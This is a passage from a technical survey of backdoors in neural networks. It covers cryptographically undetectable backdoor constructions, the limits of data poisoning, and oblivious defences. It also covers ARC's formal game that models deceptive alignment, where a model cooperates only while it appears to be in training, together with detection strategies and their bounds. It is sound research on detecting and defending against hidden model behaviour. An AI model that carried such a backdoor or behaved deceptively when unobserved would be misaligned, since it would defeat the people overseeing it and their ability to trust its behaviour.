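1. Start from *C* and add the same test, but with a truly random string *r* of 2λ bits in place of *G*(*s*). The generator has at most 2^λ possible outputs out of 2^(2λ) strings, so except with probability 2^(−λ) no input can pass the test. The new circuit then computes the same function as *C*, and iO makes the two indistinguishable once they are the same size.
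2. Replace *r* with *G*(*s*). Because *G* is pseudorandom, no efficient algorithm notices this change either, although the test can now succeed.

On its own this would be another password, since anyone who saw one trigger would learn *s*. The full construction therefore also requires a valid signature on the main part of the input, which makes the backdoor non-replicable. For a network with continuous inputs, the attacker puts the seed and the signature in the least significant digits, so a trigger can be arbitrarily close to the original input.

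The result covers networks trained by any method, provided that a small change in the input cannot cause an arbitrarily large change in the output. It assumes iO and one-way functions. It also assumes that honest developers follow what Kalavasis and colleagues call the "honest obfuscated pipeline", in which a developer trains a network, converts it to a circuit, obfuscates the circuit, converts it back and releases only the result. The backdoored network is indistinguishable from these obfuscated networks. It would look nothing like ordinary trained weights, so a customer who expected those would immediately be suspicious.

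Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reason to obfuscate their models, because this would protect trade secrets and any personal data that someone might extract from the weights. No company can follow this pipeline yet, because provably secure iO is far too slow to run. Researchers have also proposed cryptographic backdoors for language models.

| Construction | Models covered | What the tester has | Assumption | Does seeing triggers help to make more? |
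|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Any | Queries only | One-way functions | No |
| Cosine features | One hidden layer of random cosine neurons | All weights and training data | Worst-case lattice problems | Yes |
| ReLU features | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, averaged | All weights and training data | Planted clique | Yes |
| Obfuscated networks | Any trained network that honest developers would also obfuscate | All weights | iO and one-way functions | No |

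All of these attackers write the weights themselves or choose the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data is much weaker. If training on examples labelled according to the attacker's rule for which inputs are triggers produces a model that misbehaves on the right inputs, then the training has learned that rule, so a rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

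Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule used a key that made it cryptographically hard to learn. The argument assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which are hard to get in practice. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

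### The consequence for explanation

Suppose ARC had an efficient algorithm that could take the weights of any network and produce an explanation that reliably showed whether some small vector would reverse all of the network's decisions. Applied to random cosine networks, the algorithm would separate clean models from backdoored ones. It would then also separate Gaussian vectors from pancakes, and so solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. To do this, the algorithm would only have to beat a coin flip by a tenth of a percentage point for networks of every size.

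The same reasoning applies to certificates of robustness. If an honest training algorithm produced only models whose decisions no small change to the input could reverse, an undetectable backdoor for it would produce models in which such a change could reverse any decision. No efficient procedure could certify the honest models and reject the backdoored ones, because it would then detect the backdoor.

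The backdoored cosine network has a good, short explanation, which consists of ω and the fact that every *g*ᵢ · ω is close to a half-integer. The attacker can choose ω so that most of its entries are zero. With a million input coordinates, about a thousand non-zero entries could be enough. This example is therefore consistent with Christiano's bet that explanations exist, but his bet on finding them fails here if the search has to start from the finished weights. Watching the training run wouldn't help much either, unless the observer also saw how the attacker drew the vectors.

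The signature backdoor is different. An explanation could simply state that any input with a valid signature triggers it, and someone reading the weights might well discover this. They would then understand the mechanism completely but still be unable to give a single example of a trigger.

These theorems concern what ARC calls static detection, which means deciding whether a model contains a backdoor. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that a defender may not need static detection and could instead try to recognise each trigger when it arrives. The theorems also don't rule out catching a carelessly made backdoor with an ordinary detector.

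### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Another kind of defence is to treat every model as if it might contain a backdoor, using a procedure that does no harm if there is none. Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compared this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

In a simple version from the 2022 paper, the user runs the model on many copies of *x*, each with random noise of typical size σ added to every coordinate, and averages the outputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, the averages at two inputs a distance *r* apart differ by at most about 3.8*r*/σ, even if the model has a backdoor. A trigger very close to *x* therefore cannot change the answer much. Averaging also blurs correct differences between the model's outputs for nearby inputs. If the correct answer changes by at most *L* per unit of distance and inputs have *d* coordinates, the average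 error can grow by 2*L*σ√*d*. An attacker who knows σ can also use triggers that are further away, or corrupt the model's outputs everywhere near one chosen input.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses self-correction, an idea from the 1980s, to recover the value at *x* from values at random points instead of points near *x*.

Suppose the correct function is *f*(*x*) = 7*x*, calculated modulo 101, so that every result is the remainder after dividing by 101. The correct value at 5 is 35, but an attacker has altered the model to return 0 there. The user knows that the function is linear but doesn't know the 7. They pick a random number *u*, say 40, and use the identity

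*f*(5) = *f*(5 + *u*) − *f*(*u*).

The model returns 12 for input 45 and 78 for input 40. The difference is −66, which is 35 modulo 101. The user has the right answer without running the model on 5 or finding out that anything was wrong with it.

This works because *u* and 5 + *u* are each equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers. The attacker chose which input to corrupt but has no control over *u*. If the model is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, each attempt fails with probability at most 2ε. As long as ε is small, repeating with fresh values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes the chance of failure shrink exponentially with the number of attempts.

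Inputs to real models usually do not wrap around like this. If they come from a bounded region, *x* + *u* may fall outside it, and even when it doesn't, it is no longer uniformly random. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw two points on a straight line with *x*, chosen so that each on its own is uniformly random in the region. They fit a line to the model's outputs at these two points and read off the line's value at *x*. They repeat this several times and take the median, so that a few corrupted outputs don't matter.

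The method loses accuracy as the number of dimensions *n* grows. A random point in a ball of radius 1 centred on *x* lies within distance *r* of *x* with probability *r*ⁿ, so in 100 dimensions nearly all points are close to the surface, at a typical distance of 0.99 from *x*. The two points are then only about 1/*n* apart, and extending the line from there back to *x* multiplies any error in the outputs by roughly *n*.

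| The correct labels are close to | Error of the supplied model | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | δ/20*n* | δ |
| A linear function plus harmless random noise | δ/*n* | δ/*n*^(1/10) |
| A polynomial of degree *d* | δ divided by a number of order (*nd*²)^*d* | δ |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of true-or-false inputs | Mean squared error of order τ² | Mean squared error of order τ² |

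In the first three rows, the supplied model may be arbitrarily wrong on a small fraction of inputs, but the corrected answer is accurate at every input, including any the attacker has chosen, except with negligible probability. To get answers within 0.01 in 100 dimensions, the method in the first row needs a model that is accurate to within 0.000005 on nearly all inputs. For polynomials of degree 3 in 100 dimensions, errors can grow several hundred million times larger. But the basic linear and polynomial methods need no new labelled data, and the number of times they run the model does not depend on *n*, whereas learning a linear function from scratch would take at least on the order of *n* examples.

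The method in the last row works differently. Any function of true-or-false inputs is a weighted sum of parity functions, which check whether the number of true values among certain inputs is odd or even. The function is Fourier-heavy if every non-zero weight has a magnitude of at least some threshold τ, as in small decision trees. A known algorithm finds the important parities by querying the suspect model, and the defender then estimates their weights from fresh, trustworthy data. The algorithm finds these parities in any model accurate enough to be useful, so the defender ends up with practically the same clean model whatever the attacker did.

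All these methods need only black-box access, and they require no trust in the supplied model beyond its average accuracy, which the user can measure. But the user must know something about the correct answers, for example that the true relationship is nearly linear. For the methods in the table, the inputs must also be spread evenly over the region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day help with real models. Nobody knows of any comparable structure in a task such as writing safe software.

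For a classifier, removing a backdoor's effect and detecting a trigger are closely related. A user who has a corrected label can compare it with the model's label, and a mismatch means that either the input is a trigger or the model made an ordinary mistake. The comparison is less informative for a model that writes text, because two acceptable answers may have little in common. Greg Gluch and Shafi Goldwasser examine the relation between the two defences in their 2025 paper, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*.

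## ARC's game between a backdoor attacker and a defender

ARC studies backdoors because it worries that an AI system might learn, without anyone tampering with it, to cooperate only when there are signs that it is in training. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, or scheming. In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC said that current training methods are good at improving a model's average behaviour on familiar kinds of input but guarantee little about its worst behaviour or its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

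A deceptively aligned model would look much like a backdoored one, since both behave normally on almost every input a tester is likely to try. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses this similarity to model deceptive alignment as a mathematical game.

| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original function | A model that always cooperates |
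| Backdoored function | A model that cooperates only while it seems to be in training |
| Trigger | An input suggesting that training is over |
| Attacker | The training process |

The comparison is weakest in the last row. Training has no secret key and no plan to hide anything. It also cannot select the function that would be hardest to detect, because it only makes small changes that improve a score. ARC treats training as an attacker to assume the worst case.

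Kaneko's result that poisoned labels cannot install a cryptographically hard backdoor shows how much this assumption matters. The result does not apply to ARC's game, because the attacker there chooses the backdoored function directly. It also gives little reassurance about deceptive alignment, because it concerns triggers that appear in the training data with labels demonstrating the bad behaviour, whereas a deceptive model would have learned its behaviour without such examples.

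ARC explains that the game has to restrict the attacker, who would otherwise always win, but that any particular restriction may be unrealistic. The less realistic the restriction is, the less relevant the game's results are to deceptive alignment.

### Judging one input at a time

ARC's game is about dynamic detection, where the defender has a model and one input and decides whether that input is a trigger. The 2022 theorems on undetectable backdoors concern static detection, where the defender judges the model as a whole.

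For the bank that buys a loan model, static detection means auditing the model before using it, and dynamic detection means checking each application as it comes in. Dynamic detection can be much easier, because an attacker has to submit a trigger to use the backdoor, which gives the bank the trigger to examine. An auditor would have to find a trigger among perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or find some other sign of the backdoor. Someone who has read the weights could use dynamic detection to catch triggers for the signature backdoor.

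Dynamic detection is enough if the defender can still act after the trigger arrives, for instance by holding back the application. Christiano and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for deceptive alignment, because a developer can run a monitoring system alongside the model.

### The rules

The game starts with a class *F* of functions that take *n*-bit inputs and return 0 or 1. For example, *F* could be all the functions that networks of a certain architecture can compute. (For a model with longer outputs, one can consider one output bit at a time.) The attacker knows the defender's strategy from the start.

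1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution *D* over the inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. A random draw from *D* determines the trigger *x*\*.
3. The attacker sees *x*\* and chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It has to disagree with *f* on the trigger, and may disagree with *f* on a random input with probability at most ε:

   *f*\*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*\*), and Pr[*f*\*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] ≤ ε for *x* drawn from *D*.

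4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input from *D*, or *f*\* with the trigger *x*\*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. They win if they accept the original function or reject the backdoored one. They also win if they receive a backdoored function that breaks the conditions in step 3.

The defender has white-box access to the function they are given. They also know ε and can sample random inputs from *D*, labelled by that same function. If they are given *f*\*, the labels come from *f*\*, and they cannot consult *f*.

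The class *F* is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so only a confidence above 1/2 is meaningful.

In the bank's case, *D* describes the applications that normally arrive and *f* is an honest model. A random applicant dislikes the model's decision and pays the company to reverse it. The company may replace the model with any other in the class, as long as the decision changes for at most a fraction ε of applications. The bank then sees a model and an application, and must work out whether somebody paid for this decision.

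### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could design both functions around it. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a class of very simple functions that work like combination locks. Each function returns 1 on a single *n*-bit string, its combination, and 0 on every other string. All inputs are equally likely.

The attacker picks two random strings, *a* and *b*. The original lock *f* has the combination *a*, the backdoored lock *f*\* has the combination *b*, and the trigger is *a*. The two locks disagree on *a*, as the rules require, and otherwise only on *b*.

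- If they receive *f*, they see a lock with a random combination *a* and an unrelated random input.
- If they receive *f*\*, they see a lock with a random combination *b* and the input *a*, which is again random and unrelated to the combination.

With a small adjustment for the case where *a* and *b* are equal, the two situations are identical, so no amount of computing power can distinguish them. The attacker has removed an oddity from the original function, rather than adding one as might be expected.

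The trigger in this example is random, but the attacker knows it before choosing *f*. The actual rules make the attacker commit to *f* first. Suppose the attacker picks a lock with the combination *a*, and the draw then produces a trigger *x*\*. Almost certainly, *x*\* differs from *a*, so *f* returns 0 on it and *f*\* must return 1. The only lock that does so has the combination *x*\*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1 on the given input, and will almost never be wrong.

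*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which the defender trains the model, and the attacker then tries to find inputs that cause many errors but look like ordinary ones. This attacker chooses the inputs but has no control over the distribution, whereas ARC's attacker chooses the distribution but not the trigger. Głuch and colleagues point out that neither game is simply harder for the defender. They find a defence for every learning task of bounded VC dimension, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, and VC dimension also determines who wins ARC's game.

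### The VC dimension

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. A class *shatters* a set of *m* inputs if its functions can label them with all 2ᵐ combinations of 0s and 1s. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

The functions that return 1 inside some interval of the number line and 0 outside it have VC dimension 2. They can label two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points 1, 0, 1 from left to right, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The locks have VC dimension 1, because no lock returns 1 on two different strings.

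Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a defender with unlimited computing time, the VC dimension *d* determines the best possible confidence up to a constant factor. Some strategy achieves at least 1 − 15*d*ε against every attacker, and for any strategy, some attacker can limit the defender's confidence to at most 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2. Where either formula gives less than 1/2, the bound is 1/2, since the defender can always guess. For a class of VC dimension 10, this gives the following.

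| ε | Some defender wins at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.85% | 99.9955% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85% | 99.55% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 95.5% |
| 1 in 9 | 50% | 50% |

The two columns differ widely, but both depend on the product *d*ε. The defender can be almost certain of winning if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

### An attack that leaves no trace

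The defender cannot do better because *D* could be uniform over *d* inputs that the class shatters. The attacker then picks one of the 2ᵈ labellings of these inputs at random as the original function. Given the trigger, the attacker flips its label and leaves the others unchanged. The resulting function is also in the class, which contains every labelling of these inputs. The two functions disagree on one of the *d* inputs, so this attack needs ε = 1/*d*.

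Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, and the defender receives the input C and a function that labels the three inputs 0, 1, 0. Either this is the original function, or the original labels were 0, 1, 1 and the attacker flipped the last one. The attacker was equally likely to start from either labelling, and C was equally likely to come up in both cases, so the defender has no reason to prefer one explanation. Reading the code doesn't help if the attacker always uses the same code for the same labelling.

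Strictly speaking, the attacker chooses one particular *f*. But the defender's strategy has to work for every *f*, and it cannot do better on the worst *f* than on average.

For smaller values of ε, the attacker gives *d* − 1 of the inputs a probability of ε each and the last input the rest. The attack works only if the trigger is one of the *d* − 1 rare inputs, which happens with probability (*d* − 1)ε. In those cases the defender can only guess and loses half the time, so its overall chance of winning is at most 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2. With *d* = 10 and ε = 1/1,000, the trigger is a rare input 0.9% of the time, so the defender may lose 0.45% of games.

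### A defence by relearning and voting

If the defender knew the original function's output on the given input, they could compare it with the output of the function they were given and reject if the two differed. They don't have the original function, but the one they were given agrees with it almost everywhere, so they can try to learn the original output from that.

The defender draws random inputs, labels them using the function they were given, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the label of the given input from these examples alone. They repeat this many times with fresh examples and reject the input if most of the predictions differ from the function's own label. ARC calls this strategy "distillation plus ensembling".

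The defender has to compromise on the number of examples in each round. If the defender holds *f*\*, each example has up to an ε chance of having a label the attacker changed, and a single wrong label may spoil the prediction. Using fewer examples reduces this risk, but with too few, the learning algorithm will predict badly even if all the labels are right.

Christiano and colleagues use a prediction method developed by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Given *m* − 1 labelled examples and one new input, the method first ignores the labels and lists every way that functions in the class can label these *m* inputs. It links any two labellings that differ on exactly one input and gives each link a direction. If the examples' labels leave both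 answers open for the new input, the two remaining labellings are linked, and the method predicts the answer given by the labelling that the link points to.

If the class has VC dimension *d*, one can always choose the directions so that at most *d* links lead away from each labelling. The prediction is wrong only when the link for the new input leads away from the true labelling. Since the *m* inputs all come from the same distribution, each was equally likely to be the new one, and at most *d* of them would have produced an error, so the chance of a wrong prediction is at most *d*/*m*. For the locks, every link can point towards the labelling that is 0 everywhere, so the method predicts 0 unless the other labels rule it out, much like the simple defence above.

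The defence needs the trigger to be random for this argument to work. The bound of *d*/*m* applies to a new input drawn from *D* independently of *f*. An attacker who could choose the trigger might pick an input on which the method fails.

The proof sets *m*, the number of examples per round, just above 1/(5ε). For *d* = 10 and ε = 1/100,000, each round uses 20,000 examples, and the defender runs 2,000 rounds.

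- If the defender holds *f*\*, the chance that a round contains any altered label is at most 20,000 × 1/100,000, or one in five. The rounds use independent examples, so the chance that a quarter or more of them contain one is less than *e*⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000.
- With correct labels, a prediction is wrong with probability at most 10/20,001, or about 0.05%. If the average share of wrong predictions is 0.05%, that share can reach a quarter at most 0.2% of the time.
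- For the majority to be wrong, at least one of these two things has to happen, so the defender misses the trigger at most about 0.2% of the time.
- If the defender holds *f*, all the labels are correct. More than half the predictions are then wrong at most 0.1% of the time.

The coin makes both cases equally likely, so the defender loses about 0.15% of games at most. The 2,000 rounds use 40 million examples.

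More rounds would make altered labels even less of a problem but would not reduce the 0.2%, because some inputs may be hard to predict in every round. The bound *d*/*m* also limits only the average error. Aden-Ali and colleagues prove that, for almost any class of practical interest, some ways of directing the links satisfy this kind of average bound but occasionally produce a much larger error.

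The idea of voting comes from work on poisoned training data. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who replaces a fraction η of the *n* training examples to cause a mistake on one particular input. They split the data into about 7η*n* blocks, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote. The attacker can change only η*n* examples, and so can spoil at most about one block in seven. The lowest achievable error is proportional to *d*η, just as the defender's chance of losing ARC's game is proportional to *d*ε.

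### Looking at nearby functions

The prediction method takes exponential time because it has to search through the possible ways of directing the links. ARC still finds such results useful, because a slow theoretical method may have a fast approximation that works well in practice. For example, ordinary gradient descent could replace the optimal learning algorithm.

Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that does not learn the function again. The defender picks a random function *h* from the class, favouring functions close to the one they hold, *f*′. The probability of picking *h* is proportional to

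*P*(*h*) · exp(−*m*|*h* − *f*′|),

where *P* is a starting distribution over the class, |*h* − *f*′| is the fraction of inputs on which the two functions disagree, and *m* controls how closely the choice concentrates around *f*′. The defender rejects if *h* and *f*′ disagree on the given input.

Replacing *f* with *f*\* moves the centre of this distribution by at most ε, which changes the probability of picking any particular *h* by a factor of at most exp(2*m*ε). With *m* = 1/ε, this bound is about 7.4. So if functions near *f* rarely give the wrong output on the trigger, functions near *f*\* rarely do either, even though the attacker designed *f*\* for that trigger. For a suitable *P*, the defender's chance of losing is of order *d*ε log(1/*d*ε), only slightly worse than with voting.

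This defence needs a single random function, whereas voting needs many rounds of learning. Making small random changes to a real network's weights might approximate it. Christiano and colleagues think it is more promising than voting for catching real backdoors, but they have not tested it on any.

### What the threshold means for a neural network

The VC dimension of a neural network can be considerably larger than its number of parameters, although ARC describes the two as similar. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows that the largest possible VC dimension of a ReLU network with *W* parameters and *L* layers is of order *WL* log *W*, unless the network is extraordinarily deep. With a billion parameters and 50 layers, this is over a thousand times the parameter count, ignoring constant factors.

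Even with a VC dimension of a billion, the theorem guarantees 99% confidence only if the two functions disagree on fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion.

ARC argues that deceptive alignment would probably meet a condition of this kind. If a deceptive model disagreed with a cooperative one much more often than once in *d* inputs, the disagreements would keep appearing during training, which would remove them. This assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

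The argument does not cover backdoors of intermediate rarity. A few billion training examples would expose misbehaviour that occurs once in ten million inputs, but probably not misbehaviour that occurs once in a hundred billion, which is still far too frequent for the theorem to guarantee a good defence. This gap widens if the VC dimension is a thousand times larger. ARC acknowledges that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks. In practice, networks learn from far fewer examples than the bounds imply, which would also help a defence based on learning.

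More seriously, the defence relies on the trigger being random. New examples are unlikely to include a random trigger, so a model trained on them will probably give the original answer on the trigger. But a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by working out whether it was still in training. The inputs on which it misbehaved might be quite unlike anything in *D*, in which case the bound on prediction errors would not apply.

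Learning the function again could also reproduce the problem. The defender would be training new models on examples of good behaviour, which is how the deceptive model arose. If training tends to produce deceptive models, most of the new ones may be deceptive and could outvote the others. ARC has a similar concern about other defences that replace a strange function with a more normal one, since they would favour a general way of pursuing goals that may lead to deception.

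ARC therefore suggests changing the restriction on the attacker. One version would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it passes some test that takes a lot of resources to run. This is closer to the case of a model that waits for convincing evidence that training is over. Other versions would require the original function to come from training on a dataset, or limit the attacker's computing power. ARC also proposes giving the defender a record of all the computation the attacker did, much as a developer can watch a model being trained.

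## When a defender with limited computing power can win

A defender with unlimited time can usually win ARC's game with the voting defence, but the prediction method it relies on takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues find that whether a defender can win in polynomial time depends on the class of functions. If the class can be learned quickly, a defender can win quickly. If the class contains all circuits of polynomial size, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. For some classes in between, such as small decision trees, a defender does well by looking at how the function computes its answer.

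A class is *efficiently defendable* if there is a polynomial *p* such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε < 1/*p*(*n*, 1/δ), some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ and runs in time polynomial in *n* and 1/δ. Here *n* is the length of the input, and ε is the largest fraction of inputs on which the attacker may change the output. The definition requires a small ε because even a defender with unlimited computing power often loses when ε is close to one over the VC dimension.

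### Learning a fresh copy

Leslie Valiant introduced "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning in 1984. An algorithm efficiently PAC learns a class if it meets the following requirements for every function *f* in the class and every distribution of inputs. It receives random inputs labelled by *f*, but not the code of *f*, and outputs a hypothesis *h*, a program that runs in polynomial time. With probability at least 1 − δ′, *h* must disagree with *f* on at most a fraction ε′ of inputs. The algorithm's running time must be polynomial in *n*, 1/ε′ and 1/δ′.

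Functions that depend on only three of their *n* input bits are an easy case. With 1,000 bits there are about 166 million sets of three, and the learner can try them all and keep one that fits the examples.

Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender uses the voting strategy, but learns each fresh copy of the function with the efficient PAC learner instead of the slow prediction method.

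To win 99% of games, the defender sets both ε′ and δ′ to 1/1,200. If the labels are correct, a copy then gives the wrong answer on the current input with probability at most 1/600. If the learner needs *M* examples, the proof requires ε to be at most 1/(5*M*), so that each round has at most a one-in-five chance of containing a label the attacker changed. With 922 rounds, the defender loses at most 0.5% of games because copies are wrong despite correct labels, and at most another 0.5% because unusually many rounds contain altered labels.

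### Classes that are easier to defend than to learn

The converse is false, as a class of random functions shows. Take 2ⁿ functions, each defined by 2ⁿ coin flips, one per input. If the input distribution is spread widely, any two of these functions disagree on about half the inputs, so the attacker cannot find a second function close enough to the first. If the distribution is concentrated on a few inputs, the trigger is probably one of those, and changing the output there would push the disagreement above ε. The attacker can therefore almost never insert a valid backdoor, and a defender who accepts every function wins.

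No efficient algorithm can learn this class. For *n* = 20, an algorithm that runs for 1.5²⁰ steps, or about 3,300, can output at most about 2³³⁰⁰ different hypotheses. The probability that a particular hypothesis matches a random table on three quarters of its roughly one million entries is below 2⁻¹⁸⁹⁰⁰⁰, so almost certainly none of the hypotheses the algorithm could output matches the table that well.

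The tables are too large to store for realistic values of *n*. Christiano and colleagues avoid storing them by using a *random oracle*, an idealised random function that every program can call. They conjecture that a pseudorandom function would also work, assuming only that one-way functions exist. They have not proved this, because two different keys might produce nearly the same function.

A defence that accepts everything is not very interesting, so another version always gives the attacker a move. In this version, each function's description stores one special input and the output to return for it. The attacker can make the trigger the special input and reverse its output. The defender reads the description and rejects if the current input is the special one. An original function also has a special input, but the attacker had to choose it before the trigger was drawn, so an ordinary input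 almost never matches it.

Although this class still cannot be learned efficiently from examples, the defender needs only a single comparison because it has access to the code.

### Why obfuscated circuits defeat the defender

Christiano and colleagues prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. Even if the attacker may change a circuit's output on only one of its 2ⁿ inputs, no polynomial-time defender can win with probability 1/2 + 1/*p*(*n*) for any polynomial *p*.

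The attacker uses uniformly random inputs and a puncturable pseudorandom function *F* that returns a single bit. They pick a random key *K*, and the original function *f* is an obfuscated circuit that computes *F*(*K*, *x*). When the trigger *x*\* arrives, the attacker punctures *K* at *x*\* and writes a new program that returns a stored bit, the opposite of *F*(*K*, *x*\*), on *x*\* and uses the punctured key on all other inputs. They obfuscate this program to get *f*\*.

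The proof connects the defender's view of the original function to their view of the backdoored one through a chain of four games. In each game, the defender receives an obfuscated circuit and an input.

| Game | What the circuit contains | Input | Why no efficient defender notices the change from the previous game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The full key *K* | A fresh random *x* | |
| 2 | The full key *K* | The trigger *x*\* | *x*\* is also random and unrelated to *K*, so nothing has changed |
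| 3 | The punctured key and the correct bit for *x*\* | The trigger *x*\* | The circuit computes the same function, so iO applies |
| 4 | The punctured key and the opposite bit for *x*\* | The trigger *x*\* | The correct bit looks like a coin flip to anyone without *K* |

The defender faces the original function in game 1 and the backdoored one in game 4. Each step from one game to the next changes the defender's behaviour by at most a negligible amount, so the total change from game 1 to game 4 is also negligible.

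The move from game 2 to game 3 applies iO directly to circuits padded to the same size. The defender knows *x*\*, but the security of iO has to hold even against someone who knows where the two programs are written differently.

For the last step, suppose some defender behaved differently in games 3 and 4. Someone who holds only the punctured key, *x*\* and a bit *b* could then test whether *b* is the true value of *F*(*K*, *x*\*) or a coin flip, by storing *b* in the program, obfuscating the program and giving it to the defender. A coin flip equals the true bit half the time and its opposite the other half, so this test would keep half of the defender's advantage. The security of the puncturable function rules out any such test that runs in polynomial time. The test includes running the obfuscator, so the obfuscator has to be efficient.

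The defender has the trigger and can run the circuit on it, but without *K* they cannot tell whether the answer is right. The extra labelled examples the rules allow don't help, because the defender could generate them with the circuit.

Apart from the obfuscation, these circuits closely resemble the random functions with a special input, where the defender won by reading that input from the code. The code of these circuits also contains a special input, but no efficient algorithm can find it or even confirm a correct guess.

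The difficulty is entirely computational, because a defender with unlimited time could try every key until one matched the circuit on all inputs but one. The voting theorem also implies that, for inputs of 100 bits and a class with a VC dimension of a million, such a defender would lose less than one game in 10²² to this attacker.

Since anyone can translate a circuit into a neural network of similar size, the result also covers the class of all polynomial-size networks. The result depends on iO, although ARC suggests that a *private* puncturable function, whose altered key also hides the punctured input, might be enough for the construction.

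### Spotting a trigger in a decision tree

For small decision trees, a defender can win by running the suspect function once. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches left or right depending on its value, until it reaches a leaf marked 0 or 1. The size of a tree is its number of leaves, and the depth of a leaf is the number of different bits the tree checks on the way there. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a given leaf of depth *k* with probability 2⁻ᵏ. In a tree with *s* leaves, the chance of reaching a leaf of depth *k* or more is therefore at most *s* · 2⁻ᵏ.

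The defender runs the decision tree on the current input and rejects the input if the tree checks unusually many bits before reaching a leaf. If the bank's loan model were a decision tree, the company could reverse the decision for one applicant only by making the tree check enough details to distinguish that applicant from nearly everyone else.

To see why, let *a* be the trigger's depth in the original tree and *b* its depth in the altered one. The two paths together check at most *a* + *b* bits. Any input that matches the trigger on those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on that input as well. Inputs like this make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of the total, and the attacker may change at most a fraction ε. So

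2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ ≤ ε.

If the trees have at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, the two depths must add up to at least 40.

- The attacker chose the original tree before the trigger was drawn, so for that tree the trigger is an ordinary random input. It lands at depth 16 or more with probability at most 2¹⁰ · 2⁻¹⁶ = 2⁻⁶, or 1 in 64.
- Otherwise its depth in the original tree is 15 or less, and its depth in the altered tree must be at least 25.
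- An ordinary input lands at depth 25 or more with probability at most 2¹⁰ · 2⁻²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768.

A defender who rejects at depth 25 rarely raises a false alarm but may miss one trigger in 64. A lower cut-off balances the two errors better.

| Reject at depth | Triggers missed, at most | Ordinary inputs rejected, at most | Games lost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or more | 1 in 64 | 1 in 32,768 | 0.78% |
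| 20 or more | 1 in 2,048 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.07% |

The general theorem gives nearly the same answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that if ε < δ²/*s*², a defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ by rejecting whenever 2 to the power of minus the depth is at most δ/*s*. In this example δ must be slightly more than 2⁻¹⁰, which puts the cut-off at depth 20 and guarantees the defender wins about 99.9% of games.

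The proof needs uniform inputs, or at least independent bits. If two bits of the input nearly always agreed, an input on which they differed would be very rare, but it could still reach a shallow leaf in two trees that each checked only one of those bits.

The oblivious defence of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also works for small decision trees, but the attacker picks the input and the distribution comes from nature, whereas in ARC's game the attacker picks the distribution and the trigger is random. ARC's defender must in effect recover the original function's answer on the particular input. The oblivious defence only has to produce a corrected answer that is accurate on average and independent of anything the attacker did.

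### How hard are small trees to learn?

Whether decision trees are easier to defend than to learn depends on the distribution of inputs and on what the learner is allowed to do. For uniform inputs, nobody knows an efficient algorithm for learning polynomial-size trees from random examples alone.

The difficulty already appears in functions that depend on only a few unknown bits of the input, which computer scientists call *juntas*. A decision tree with 1,024 leaves can compute any function of ten bits, but if the input has 1,024 bits, there are more than 10²³ ways to choose which ten matter. Servedio (2025) points out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that learning polynomial-size trees efficiently requires solving this problem first. According to *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025), the best known algorithm for uniform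 random examples takes roughly *n*^(0.6*k*) steps when the function depends on *k* of *n* input bits, which here is about 10¹⁸.

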